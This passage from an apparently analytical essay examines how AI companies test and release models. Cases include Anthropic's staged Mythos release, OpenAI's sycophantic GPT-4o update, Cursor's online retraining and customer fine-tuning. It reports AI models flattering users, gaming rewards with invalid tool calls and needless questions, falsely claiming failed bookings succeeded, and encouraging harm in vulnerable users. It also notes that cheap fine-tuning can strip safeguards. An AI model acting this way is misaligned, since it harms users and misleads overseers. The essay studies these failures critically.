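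This use of the word "experiment" draws attention to who bears the risk while nobody knows how large it is. It does not require a control group, or even an intention to learn. In this sense, the release of Mythos Preview was an experiment from the first day, and the people at risk included anyone whose bank or hospital ran software that the model could break into.

In 2016 the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed sixteen conditions for judging whether such an experiment is acceptable. He based them on the principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's choices and treating them justly. Among other things, there should be no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge. Those in charge should monitor and contain the risks, increase the scale deliberately, and be able and willing to stop. The public should be able to expect some benefit, the risks and benefits should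 be shared fairly, and a democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment.

Mythos Preview does well on benefit because the partners used it to find thousands of flaws that attackers might otherwise have found first. Its record on containment is mixed. Anthropic kept the model from the general public, but outsiders reportedly used it for two weeks, so Anthropic either had not noticed them or had not managed to shut them out. In June the company began requiring customers to let it keep all traffic with its most capable models for 30 days, which should make misuse easier to trace.

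Anthropic expanded access from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months, and to the general public a week later. On June 2 it wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer, including itself, yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. On June 9 it described its own safeguards as robust enough. The two statements are hard to reconcile, although testers had by then spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, so the company had not built them in a week. In Anthropic's favour, the public received a restricted model that usually fell back on an older one for dangerous subjects.

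Anthropic showed on June 12 that it could withdraw its models after release. That evening, the American government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it suspended both new models for everyone. OpenAI could not have withdrawn GPT-2 in this way, because people already had copies.

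Anthropic complied under protest. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow bypass. The company later found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, which supports its view that the danger was small. But its objection also illustrates why van de Poel wants people to avoid becoming locked in to a technology, since the number of users had become an argument against stopping within three days of launch.

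The conditions about consent and approval fit least well. Partners could decline to take part, but people who depended on vulnerable software could not, and few of them knew about the release. (Consent is also a problem in live tests on a company's own users.) Anthropic consulted the American government, which has a democratic mandate at home but none from the many people abroad who faced the same risk. Anthropic also complained that the June order did not come from a transparent process set out in law. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

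### The cost of waiting

Withholding the model would not necessarily have been safer, because the flaws already existed and each month without access left some organisations unable to find them. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards, and thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need such tools to defend themselves. Anthropic profits from selling these tools, so its estimate is not neutral. Even so, if attackers will soon have similar models, delay mainly harms defenders.

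It also matters which organisations have to wait for access. The first partners included Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, which can afford large security teams. Smaller firms faced the same threat with fewer people and no access. The June expansion reached power, water and healthcare organisations in more than 15 countries, and by late 2026 security teams could apply for access to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* through a verification programme. This is fairer than inviting partners, though it still favours organisations whose staff have time to apply.

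Gradual release has a further limit, because some harms depend on how many people use a model. The volunteers who maintain a piece of free software may cope when 50 partners report their discoveries, but if 50,000 organisations do so, the volunteers may be unable to find the urgent reports, even if every report is accurate. Randomising the order of access would not reveal this problem in advance, since it does not arise while most people are still waiting. Once it arises, it affects people with and without the model, so comparing the two groups may show no difference.

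## The GPT-4o update that passed its live test

An A/B test gives a company a comparison group without making anyone wait for access. The company randomly assigns some users of a live product to a new version while the rest keep the old one. OpenAI ran such a test in April 2025 on an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users liked the new version, so the company released it to everyone. It withdrew the update days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and telling them what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

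### The release procedure

OpenAI had developed several changes to the model's training, tested each separately and combined them into one candidate. It lists four kinds of check that a candidate goes through before release:

1. *Offline evaluations.* The model answers fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths and coding, and on its personality. OpenAI treats the scores as a stand-in for how useful people will find the model.
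2. *Expert testing.* Experienced staff talk with the model at length and judge whether it behaves as it should. They call this a "vibe check".
3. *Safety evaluations.* These mostly concern harm by malicious users, though they also cover high-stakes questions, for example about suicide. A poor result can block a release.
4. *A small A/B test.* The company compares the two versions on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

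The offline evaluations and the A/B test both looked good. According to a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), OpenAI had A/B tested a handful of candidates. Users preferred the winner, known inside the company as HH, to the others and were more likely to come back each day when using it.

The expert testers were less happy. OpenAI writes that some of them thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that they worried more about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the company had a more specific warning than OpenAI describes.

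No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. In the version that *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) uses, the tester asks a model for feedback on a piece of work, then asks again after adding that the user likes the work or wrote it. A second model judges which feedback is more positive, then repeats the comparison with the order reversed, in case it favours whichever comes first.

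OpenAI therefore had to choose between trusting the good test results and heeding the few experts who were uneasy. It trusted the results, and later called this "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users quickly complained about the flattery. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started moving everyone back to the previous version, which took about a day.

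Fortune quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complaining that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one of them was GG, the previous version. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding. An A/B test only compares a new version with the current one, so even if OpenAI had counted flattering replies, it would have learned only how much worse HH was than a model that already flattered people.

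### How ratings can reward flattery

When OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each reply, and the model learns to favour replies that score well. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

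A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose the total reward is

(1 − *w*) × primary score + *w* × user rating

where *w* is the weight on users' ratings. Someone shows the model a weak business plan. A frank reply gets a primary score of 8 and a user rating of 4, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. With *w* at 0.25, the frank reply wins by 7.0 to 6.75. With *w* at 0.30, the flattering reply wins by 6.9 to 6.8. A small change in one weight has reversed what the model learns, though nobody decided to reward flattery and the primary signal still scores frankness higher.

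OpenAI offered this explanation as an early assessment. It also mentioned changes to memory and to the freshness of the training data, and said that each change had looked beneficial by itself. Testing the changes one at a time could not show their combined effect. In its two accounts of the episode, OpenAI does not mention comparing the update with a version trained without the ratings, which would have shown how much the ratings contributed.

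If the ratings were partly to blame, the A/B test was a poor safeguard against them. OpenAI had trained the model to earn approval from users and then checked whether users approved. A mistake in the first step would tend to look like success in the second. (The loop is tighter still when a company keeps retraining a deployed model on its users' responses, as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has done.)

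### What the A/B test measured

As an experiment, the April test was better than most of what companies do before a release. OpenAI randomly assigned users to the old or new version. They were ordinary users with their own questions, so the test avoided the artificial setting and unusual subjects that List worries about in laboratories. There is no reason to doubt that the new version caused the higher approval.

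But approval was the wrong thing to measure, or at least far from enough. Random assignment makes a difference between two groups trustworthy, but only for the outcomes the researcher recorded.

Suppose a company gives each version to 100,000 users, who have one conversation each, and a few conversations contain a seriously harmful reply, such as one encouraging someone in a manic episode to stop taking their medication.

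| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations the user approves of | 70,000 | 73,000 |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 10 | 20 |

Approval has risen by three percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.2 points, so the gain is too large to be luck. Harmful replies have doubled, but even if all 20 users who received one disapproved, approval would fall by only 0.02 points. Some of them would probably approve, since a person with a delusion may well be pleased to have it called an insight.

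OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each person had one conversation a week, the old version in the example would give 50,000 harmful replies a week and the new one 100,000.

Counting the harmful replies would help, but the test would also have to be larger, because a test that is large enough to measure approval can easily be far too small to detect harm. If the two versions were equally dangerous, chance would still produce a gap as wide as 10 against 20 about one time in ten. With 400,000 users per version, the expected counts are 40 and 80, and chance would produce a gap that wide less than one time in 1,000.

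A company that has both figures still has to weigh them against each other. The new version produces 3,000 more satisfied conversations for every 10 more harmful replies, so releasing it is a good trade only if one harmful reply matters less than 300 satisfied conversations. A company that releases it without counting the harmful replies makes the same trade without knowing how many come with the gain in satisfaction.

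The numbers in the example are invented, but real harm may well be concentrated in a small group. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test of 100,000 people would include about 70 such users. The newspaper also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Those cases can't be attributed to HH in particular, because it was the default for only a few days and many of the conversations involved other versions.

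### How far approval can mislead

Other experiments suggest that people like flattery even when it does them no good. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more, though the replies worsened their judgement. In a study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

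However, people do not want unlimited flattery. Participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) did not want a model more sycophantic than the ordinary one, and they preferred the newer GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o. The study also concludes that existing models are not sycophantic enough to make people's choices diverge. This is reassuring about the average user, but it is little evidence about unusual users. The results also suggest that a company optimising for approval will arrive at the amount of flattery people enjoy, which may be more than is good for them.

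Approval can also change with time. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops. Users may enjoy compliments at first but tire of them within days. That could explain why a version that won its A/B test drew so many complaints, but it could also be that users who complain in public differ from the rest. The ratings HH received after its release might help decide between these explanations, but OpenAI has not published them.

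Daily return, the other measure on which HH did well, is even harder to interpret. A person may come back because the product is useful or because they depend on it. MIT Media Lab reports that in joint research with OpenAI, extended daily use of ChatGPT was associated with worse outcomes. It stresses that this is a correlation and that lonely people may simply use chatbots more.

An experiment can separate the two if it measures the right thing. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The longer break reduced loneliness (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers. Still, in an A/B test that counted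 only ratings and visits, the fourteen-day break would have looked like a severe failure.

### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including those involving deception and personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B results look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to its expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

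OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that sycophancy fell in both offline tests and early A/B tests. The offline score dropped from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In live use, sycophantic replies became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These improvements are large, but the earlier model was sycophantic. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the tests may overstate the gain if they graded replies in a similar way.

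In October 2025 OpenAI compared two versions of ChatGPT's default model, dated August 15 and October 3, on new tests for emotional reliance and mental health. By that November, when it launched GPT-5.1, it had added both topics to its standard review before release. By May 2026 its live experiments covered them too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that staff reviewed safety during these experiments and saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance.

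The August 2026 update to ChatGPT is the most revealing comparison with April 2025, because in both cases one kind of test pointed to a problem and the live experiment did not. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes long conversations with simulated users that OpenAI had designed to be difficult. In the conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policy fell from 96.7% with the previous model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which means the share that violated it tripled. OpenAI called the change statistically significant but released the model because its live experiment had shown no increase in violations.

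This was a better decision than the one in 2025, since the live experiment had at least tested for the behaviour in question. The simulated users were much harder to handle than ordinary ones, so both results could be correct. But the live experiment may have been too small to detect a rise in such rare behaviour, and OpenAI did not publish its size or the rates it found. OpenAI promised to investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed, as it had in May in almost the same words.

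The previous model, GPT-5.5 Instant, had changed a good deal while keeping the same name. Its score on that self-harm test rose from 83.9% at launch to 85.2% after an update in May and 96.7% after another in June.

The pressure to please users has continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that users were not connecting with the new, safer version, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI's later method of replaying past conversations at least doesn't depend on whether users enjoyed the replies.

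### Consent and the Facebook experiment

The people in the April A/B test did not know which version they had. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it did not formally announce the full release either, although Altman mentioned it on social media. Does a company need permission to experiment on its users this way?

Facebook faced that question in 2014. For one week in January 2012, it had changed the News Feed, the stream of friends' posts, for 689,003 people. It hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another. It also hid a similar number of posts, chosen at random, from control groups. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words in their own posts, about one fewer per thousand words, and slightly more negative ones.

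Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published these results in the journal PNAS in June 2014, prompting an outcry. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* identifies two main complaints, that people had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's ordinary terms of service and that nobody outside had meaningfully reviewed the ethics of the study. The researchers maintained that accepting the terms counted as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of them worked, had decided that its review board didn't need to oversee the study because Facebook had run it for internal purposes.

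The journal responded in July with Verma's *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. American rules for research on people usually call for informed consent and a chance to opt out, but as a private company Facebook did not have to follow them. Verma defended the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook's data collection may not have been fully consistent with those principles. The dispute left a gap in the rules, since a university running the same experiment would probably have needed consent or a formal waiver.

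OpenAI's test falls into that gap, and there is a good case for treating it as research on people. The company randomly assigned people to different treatments to learn how they would react. Some were confiding in the product about their health or their marriages, and those who would have objected had no way to refuse. Outside review would also have had a practical benefit, because reviewers normally ask what harm a study might do and how the researchers would notice it. In April 2025, OpenAI had no good answer to the second question.

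The obvious reply is that releasing an update without a test is worse. A company can change its product for everyone at once, and few people call that an experiment. If it first gives the change to 1% of 500 million users, a dangerous version reaches 5 million people instead of all 500 million. If tests required strict consent and releases required none, companies would have a reason to stop testing. They might also publish fewer of the tests they do run, since Facebook drew far more anger for an experiment it reported than companies do for unpublished ones.

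This is a strong argument for testing, but only if the test can detect the danger. The April test could not detect it. OpenAI exposed a small group of users to the update first, then released it to everyone else partly because of the test results. A company that defends secret tests on the grounds that they protect users should show that it measures harm and will stop when it finds some.

Asking every participant for consent would bring back the awareness and participation effects that List describes, which is a reason to use OpenAI's volunteer stage alongside an A/B test rather than in place of one. A company could also let people opt out of all experiments, tell participants afterwards which version they had, and submit tests that might affect mental health to outside review, which a test of a button's colour would not need. None of these steps would spoil the comparison.

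Telling users about versions and letting them choose does not remove the harm, however. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that many users had grown attached to GPT-4o and protested when GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025, and that OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. By the time OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) put at roughly 100,000 people. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a new default model and let paying users keep the old one for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). This treats customers more fairly, but the people who most want to keep a flattering model may be the ones it harms, even if they consent to using it.

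## Cursor's models, retrained on their users' responses

OpenAI trained its April 2025 update partly on users' ratings, tested it, and released it once. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has repeated this process several times a day. It gives programmers one version of a model, turns their reactions into rewards, trains the next version on those rewards, and releases it within hours. Engineers call this repeated updating of a deployed model "online training".

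### A reward for each suggestion

Cursor described the method in September 2025 for Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to over 400 million requests a day.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified rule. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, then

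expected reward for a suggestion = 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance that the programmer will accept it is above 25%. Cursor's actual rule also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other parts of the code.

Cursor uses a training method called a policy gradient, in which the model varies its suggestions at random and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The calculation works only with responses to the current version, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to users to collect fresh data. In 2025 one round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

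The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the main benefit was fewer unwanted ones.

### A new checkpoint every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does more than Tab. It reads files, runs commands and edits code at the user's request. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a cycle of about five hours:

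1. Cursor serves a checkpoint to users and collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from their interactions with it.
2. It converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. It adjusts all the model's weights accordingly.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through its test suites and looks for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, the new checkpoint replaces the old one.

One of the suites is CursorBench, which Epoch AI describes as a set of coding tasks taken from real Cursor sessions and scored for correctness. Like OpenAI's replayed conversations, these tasks come from earlier use.

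Cursor trains its models on live users' responses because a programmer is much harder to simulate than a computer. Simulating the computer is also difficult. Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake.

Cursor also ran an A/B test on Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency (the delay before a response) fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Cursor did not publish the number of users, the length of the test or the margins of error. The faster responses may explain some of the improvement in satisfaction. It is unclear how many versions of the model the figures cover. At Cursor's fastest pace, a test lasting one week would span about 33 updates, and its result would average over all of them.

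### Rewards without help

Composer twice learned to improve its reward without helping the user. The first case involved tool calls, the instructions the model issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1. A valid attempt at a task with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while a discarded attempt contributes 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

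In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so the model was not penalised for code it did not write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. This resembles the "confirmation hacking" that OpenAI counted in ChatGPT, and it is hard to penalise because users sometimes need to be asked a question. Cursor saw the rate of editing fall steeply in its monitoring and changed the reward. It does not explain how it found the broken calls, or how long either habit affected users.

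Jackson and colleagues think online training makes such reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but people trying to get work done will notice that something is wrong, so each attempt, they write, "essentially becomes a bug report".

I think this is only partly right. Cursor caught the needless questions by watching a statistic, and a company can watch statistics in a simulation too. Cursor reports in *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) that its monitoring tools caught the model cheating on simulated tasks, where no customer was relying on the answers. In one task, the model recovered deleted code from a leftover cache file. Users can report only what they notice, so an edit with a hidden security flaw may stay in the code for years and count as a success the whole time.

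Training on feedback can also produce a model that treats different users differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a small model on ratings from simulated users. As a booking assistant, the model learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through, because users could not see the error. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would reward the encouragement, even when they were only 2% of users, and behaved properly with the others. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no substantial increase in either. Cursor's feedback is probably better than these ratings, because programmers can run their code to see whether it works.

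### What is left of the laboratory

Cursor's loop includes two kinds of controlled comparison. Its A/B tests compare versions of the model. The random variation in the model's suggestions also amounts to a huge number of tiny experiments, but these compare one possible suggestion with another, so they can't show whether this week's model is better than last month's.

Each checkpoint is also a fixed version, and Cursor releases exactly the one it tests, which many developers can't claim. But the test results go out of date within hours. If an outside evaluator took two weeks to examine a checkpoint, Cursor could have released 67 newer ones by the time the evaluator finished.

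Cursor chooses the conditions in its test suites but not in the interactions that supply the rewards, where users do. The training loop has no containment, because it works by showing people suggestions before anyone knows whether they are good. A programmer can ignore a bad suggestion from Tab, but that is less of a safeguard with Composer, which can run commands.

### A model that changes its own training data

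Without containment, the model can also affect the people whose responses train its successor. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank retrains the model on the outcome, the model learns partly from the effects of the bank's earlier decisions.

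Perdomo and colleagues worked out when repeated retraining settles down. Let θ stand for the model's parameters (its weights), and let D(θ) be the data that people produce when the company deploys that model. Each retraining picks the parameters with the lowest average loss (a measure of error) on the data from the previous model:

next θ = the parameters that minimise average loss on D(current θ)

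From any starting point, this process converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

- ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning the most that the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the error must rise as the parameters move away from their best values.
- β is the smoothness of the loss, meaning the most that its slope can change when the parameters or the data shift by one unit.

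This condition requires people to react weakly enough to the model, relative to how firmly the data determine the best parameters. If ε is at least γ/β, retraining may never settle, though it sometimes will.

For example, let θ be how detailed a model's explanations are, on a scale that starts at 0. People get used to detail, so the level they ask for averages 1 + εθ, and each retraining sets θ to that average. With the loss ½(*z* − θ)², where *z* is the level one user asks for, β and γ both equal 1, so the condition is ε < 1.

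| Retraining | θ if ε = 0.5 | θ if ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Third | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| Fourth | 1.875 | 5.37 |

When ε is 0.5, θ approaches 2, where users ask for exactly what they get. When ε is 1.2, users always ask for more than they get, and θ grows without limit.

A loop can settle without finding a good model. These users originally wanted a level of 1, and the loop moves them to 2 because the model has changed what they ask for. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that a stable model can be far from the best one available, even by the developer's own measure of error.

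The theorem guarantees nothing about Composer, because it requires a minimum curvature that the loss of a large neural network generally lacks. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reports that retraining has still reached stable points with some neural networks. Cursor has not published an estimate of how strongly its users react to its models. Users could well adapt to Tab, for instance by writing code in a style that it predicts easily. The acceptance rate would then rise partly because the users had changed.

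### Products that learn without retraining

A product can also change while the model's weights stay the same. The agents in *Learning on the Job* (2026) have frozen weights and learn through a memory of past tasks. The weaker kind of feedback they receive after each task is like a customer confirming that a problem is solved, while the stronger kind gives the correct sequence of actions after a failure. A company can also rewrite the system prompt, as OpenAI did to reduce GPT-4o's flattery, or change how requests are routed among several models.

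Such changes are easier to inspect than new weights. An engineer can read a prompt or a note in memory and delete a bad one, but nobody can read a list of what the model learned from a weight update. Earlier tests of the model itself remain valid, but they may be a poor guide to the product's behaviour, which a new prompt or memory can change a great deal. If each customer's agent keeps its own memory, there may soon be as many versions as customers. To repeat an old test, a company would have to save the prompt, memory and routing rules along with the checkpoint.

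Freezing the weights does not remove the feedback problem either, because a memory built from users' responses still reflects how the product behaved when users gave those responses.

### How common online training is

In 2025, Cursor called its approach unusual because most other developers trained on fixed datasets and released a new model every few months. Research from 2026 suggests that this had not changed much. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes current language models as largely static, because learning new tasks often makes a model worse at old ones. It warns that models that keep learning could drift into unsafe behaviour after passing their tests. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls the main way of improving models "fundamentally *offline*", and *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) finds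 that effective methods for learning directly from users were still lacking. These are general impressions, and two of the three papers introduce their own methods. A company could also train on its users' responses without announcing it.

It is not clear whether Cursor still retrains its models on users' responses. Its account of Composer 2.5 emphasises simulated tasks and does not mention live updates. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), from the same week, does not mention live updates either. Cursor may have stopped them, or may not have thought them worth mentioning again.

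Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that online training should be much more common. They say the world is too complicated for a model to learn fully in advance, and it keeps changing, so freezing a model only postpones the problem. In their view, a model should keep learning as long as the company can still measure how well it is doing. Besides Tab, they cite the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose system for matching drivers with riders began learning from live results in 2021 and brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue. Before the global rollout, Lyft ran extensive switchback experiments, which alternate between the old system and the new one.

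Both examples have a result that is easy to record, an accepted suggestion or a completed ride. A chatbot that gives marriage advice has no comparable result, so the case for training it online is much weaker.

### Many small updates or a few large ones

An advantage of frequent updates is that if a five-hour-old checkpoint has a problem, engineers know roughly when it began and can restore the previous checkpoint. OpenAI took about a day to undo its GPT-4o update, which combined several changes. Small updates should also do less damage before anyone notices, though restoring a checkpoint does not remove bad code that users have already accepted.

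But a test needs about 100 times as many users to detect an effect one tenth as large. So a company that splits a large update into ten equal steps would need about 1,000 times as much data to test every step as well as it could test the whole update at once.

In practice, tests will miss some small losses. Suppose a model solves 70% of a suite of 1,000 tasks. The standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so a drop of 0.2 points is too small to detect. If every update lowers the score by 0.2 points, the model will solve only 60% after 50 updates, even though each checkpoint could look as good as the one before. At Cursor's fastest pace, 50 updates take little more than ten days.

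The remedy is to compare new checkpoints with a much older one as well. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running AI systems safely, recommends testing every update on a permanent set of cases and a fresh set. It also proposes a simple measure of drift:

drift = share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes

An outcome here is a type of action, such as answering or passing the request to a person, so the measure misses changes in the content of an answer. It can also miss changes that add up over many updates. If 100 updates in a row each change 0.5% of outcomes, the last version may differ from the first on as many as half of all requests, or on none if the changes cancel out. A company has to compare the first and last versions directly to find out.

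Small steps do not necessarily fix the feedback problem either. In the example with ε at 1.2, if each retraining moves θ only a tenth of the way towards the users' average, θ still reaches about 8.5 after 50 updates, and its growth is accelerating. Smaller steps do help if users' responses move in the opposite direction to θ. If their average response is 1 − 1.2θ, full retraining gives 1, −0.2, 1.24 and ever wider swings, but moving θ halfway towards the average each time soon settles it near 0.45.

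A small change to the weights may also cause a large change in behaviour. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved that no test of a model's inputs and outputs can guarantee its behaviour after even one further update. A company therefore cannot rely on one checkpoint's test results to certify the next, though the proof does not show how often ordinary updates go wrong.

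In *Learning through Discernment*, which has the best evidence on accumulation, Kongsilp (2026) retrained small models every night, in some cases for a year. The models practised shopping online for simulated users, and a judge decided which of the day's attempts they would learn from. When a model judged its own attempts and could read the user's comments, its average score out of 100 peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to its starting level of 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5. A model that learned from the true outcomes reached 64 by day 14 and never fell below 55 afterwards. So on this task the damage came from learning the wrong lessons, not from frequent updating itself.

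Many of those lessons came from polite users. In another experiment, a separate model read the users' reactions, and three of five runs collapsed after the first night because that model had misread one to three polite goodbyes as praise. A stricter reader model kept four of five runs at 53 or above for two weeks. But it accepted few lessons, and by day 60 those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though the lessons were still mostly correct. In a customer-service test where customers could not see whether the agent had done what they asked, 80% of the lessons were failures that the customer had thanked the agent for.

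Cursor's models are far larger and learn from far more people, so they may not decay like this. Cursor also has a safeguard that these experiments lacked. Kongsilp tested the shopping models regularly but always kept the new version, however badly it did. Going back to the previous night's version after a bad result would have stopped the sudden collapses. Stopping the slow declines would have required comparing each version with the best earlier one, not just the previous night's.

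A company can make the same comparison with real users by keeping a small, randomly chosen group on one old checkpoint for several months. Those users would have to use an older product, but the company would learn whether hundreds of small updates had added up to an improvement.

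## Fine-tuning by customers after release

Cursor can test each new version of its models before users get it, because Cursor makes every version itself. A developer whose customers fine-tune its model may never see the versions they create.

What customers can change depends on whether they have the model's weights. In a hosted service such as OpenAI's, the weights stay on the host's computers. The customer chooses a starting model and uploads a file of at least ten example requests with the desired replies, according to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*. OpenAI uses the examples to update the model's weights, usually within minutes or hours, and gives the customer access to the new version under its own name. The starting model can itself be a fine-tuned one, so a customer's version may have been fine-tuned several times since OpenAI tested the original.

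If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them and train the model further on any data, including data meant to remove its safety training. They can also connect it to any tools, and they don't have to tell the developer.

### One tested model, many versions

The developer has tested one model, but the public meets a family of models derived from it. A result for the original applies to a customer's version only if the behaviour in question survives the customer's changes. For any kind of misbehaviour,

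rate in the customer's version = rate in the original + change caused by fine-tuning

The developer has measured the rate in the original model, but usually nobody has measured how much the customer's fine-tuning changes it. The change may be zero, or negative if the customer trains the model to be more careful.

A developer could estimate how typical customers' fine-tuning changes a model by training many copies on similar data. If 300 randomly chosen training jobs produced no unsafe version, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such jobs would. But a 1% rate would still mean 500 unsafe versions if 50,000 customers each ran one job. The estimate also doesn't cover attackers, who would look for changes that make the model unsafe.

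Early research focused on attackers. Stanford HAI describes an experiment in which fine-tuning a model on ten harmful examples overrode many of its safeguards and cost $0.20 on OpenAI's service.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Customers can also end up with a badly behaved model without meaning to remove any safeguards. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this effect in February 2025 and published the journal account, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment pointing it out. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks.

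The fine-tuned GPT-4o also gave unexpected answers to questions unrelated to its fine-tuning, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers called for AI to enslave humans, gave illegal advice or praised Nazi ideology. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Among other fine-tuned models, the rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this effect "emergent misalignment".

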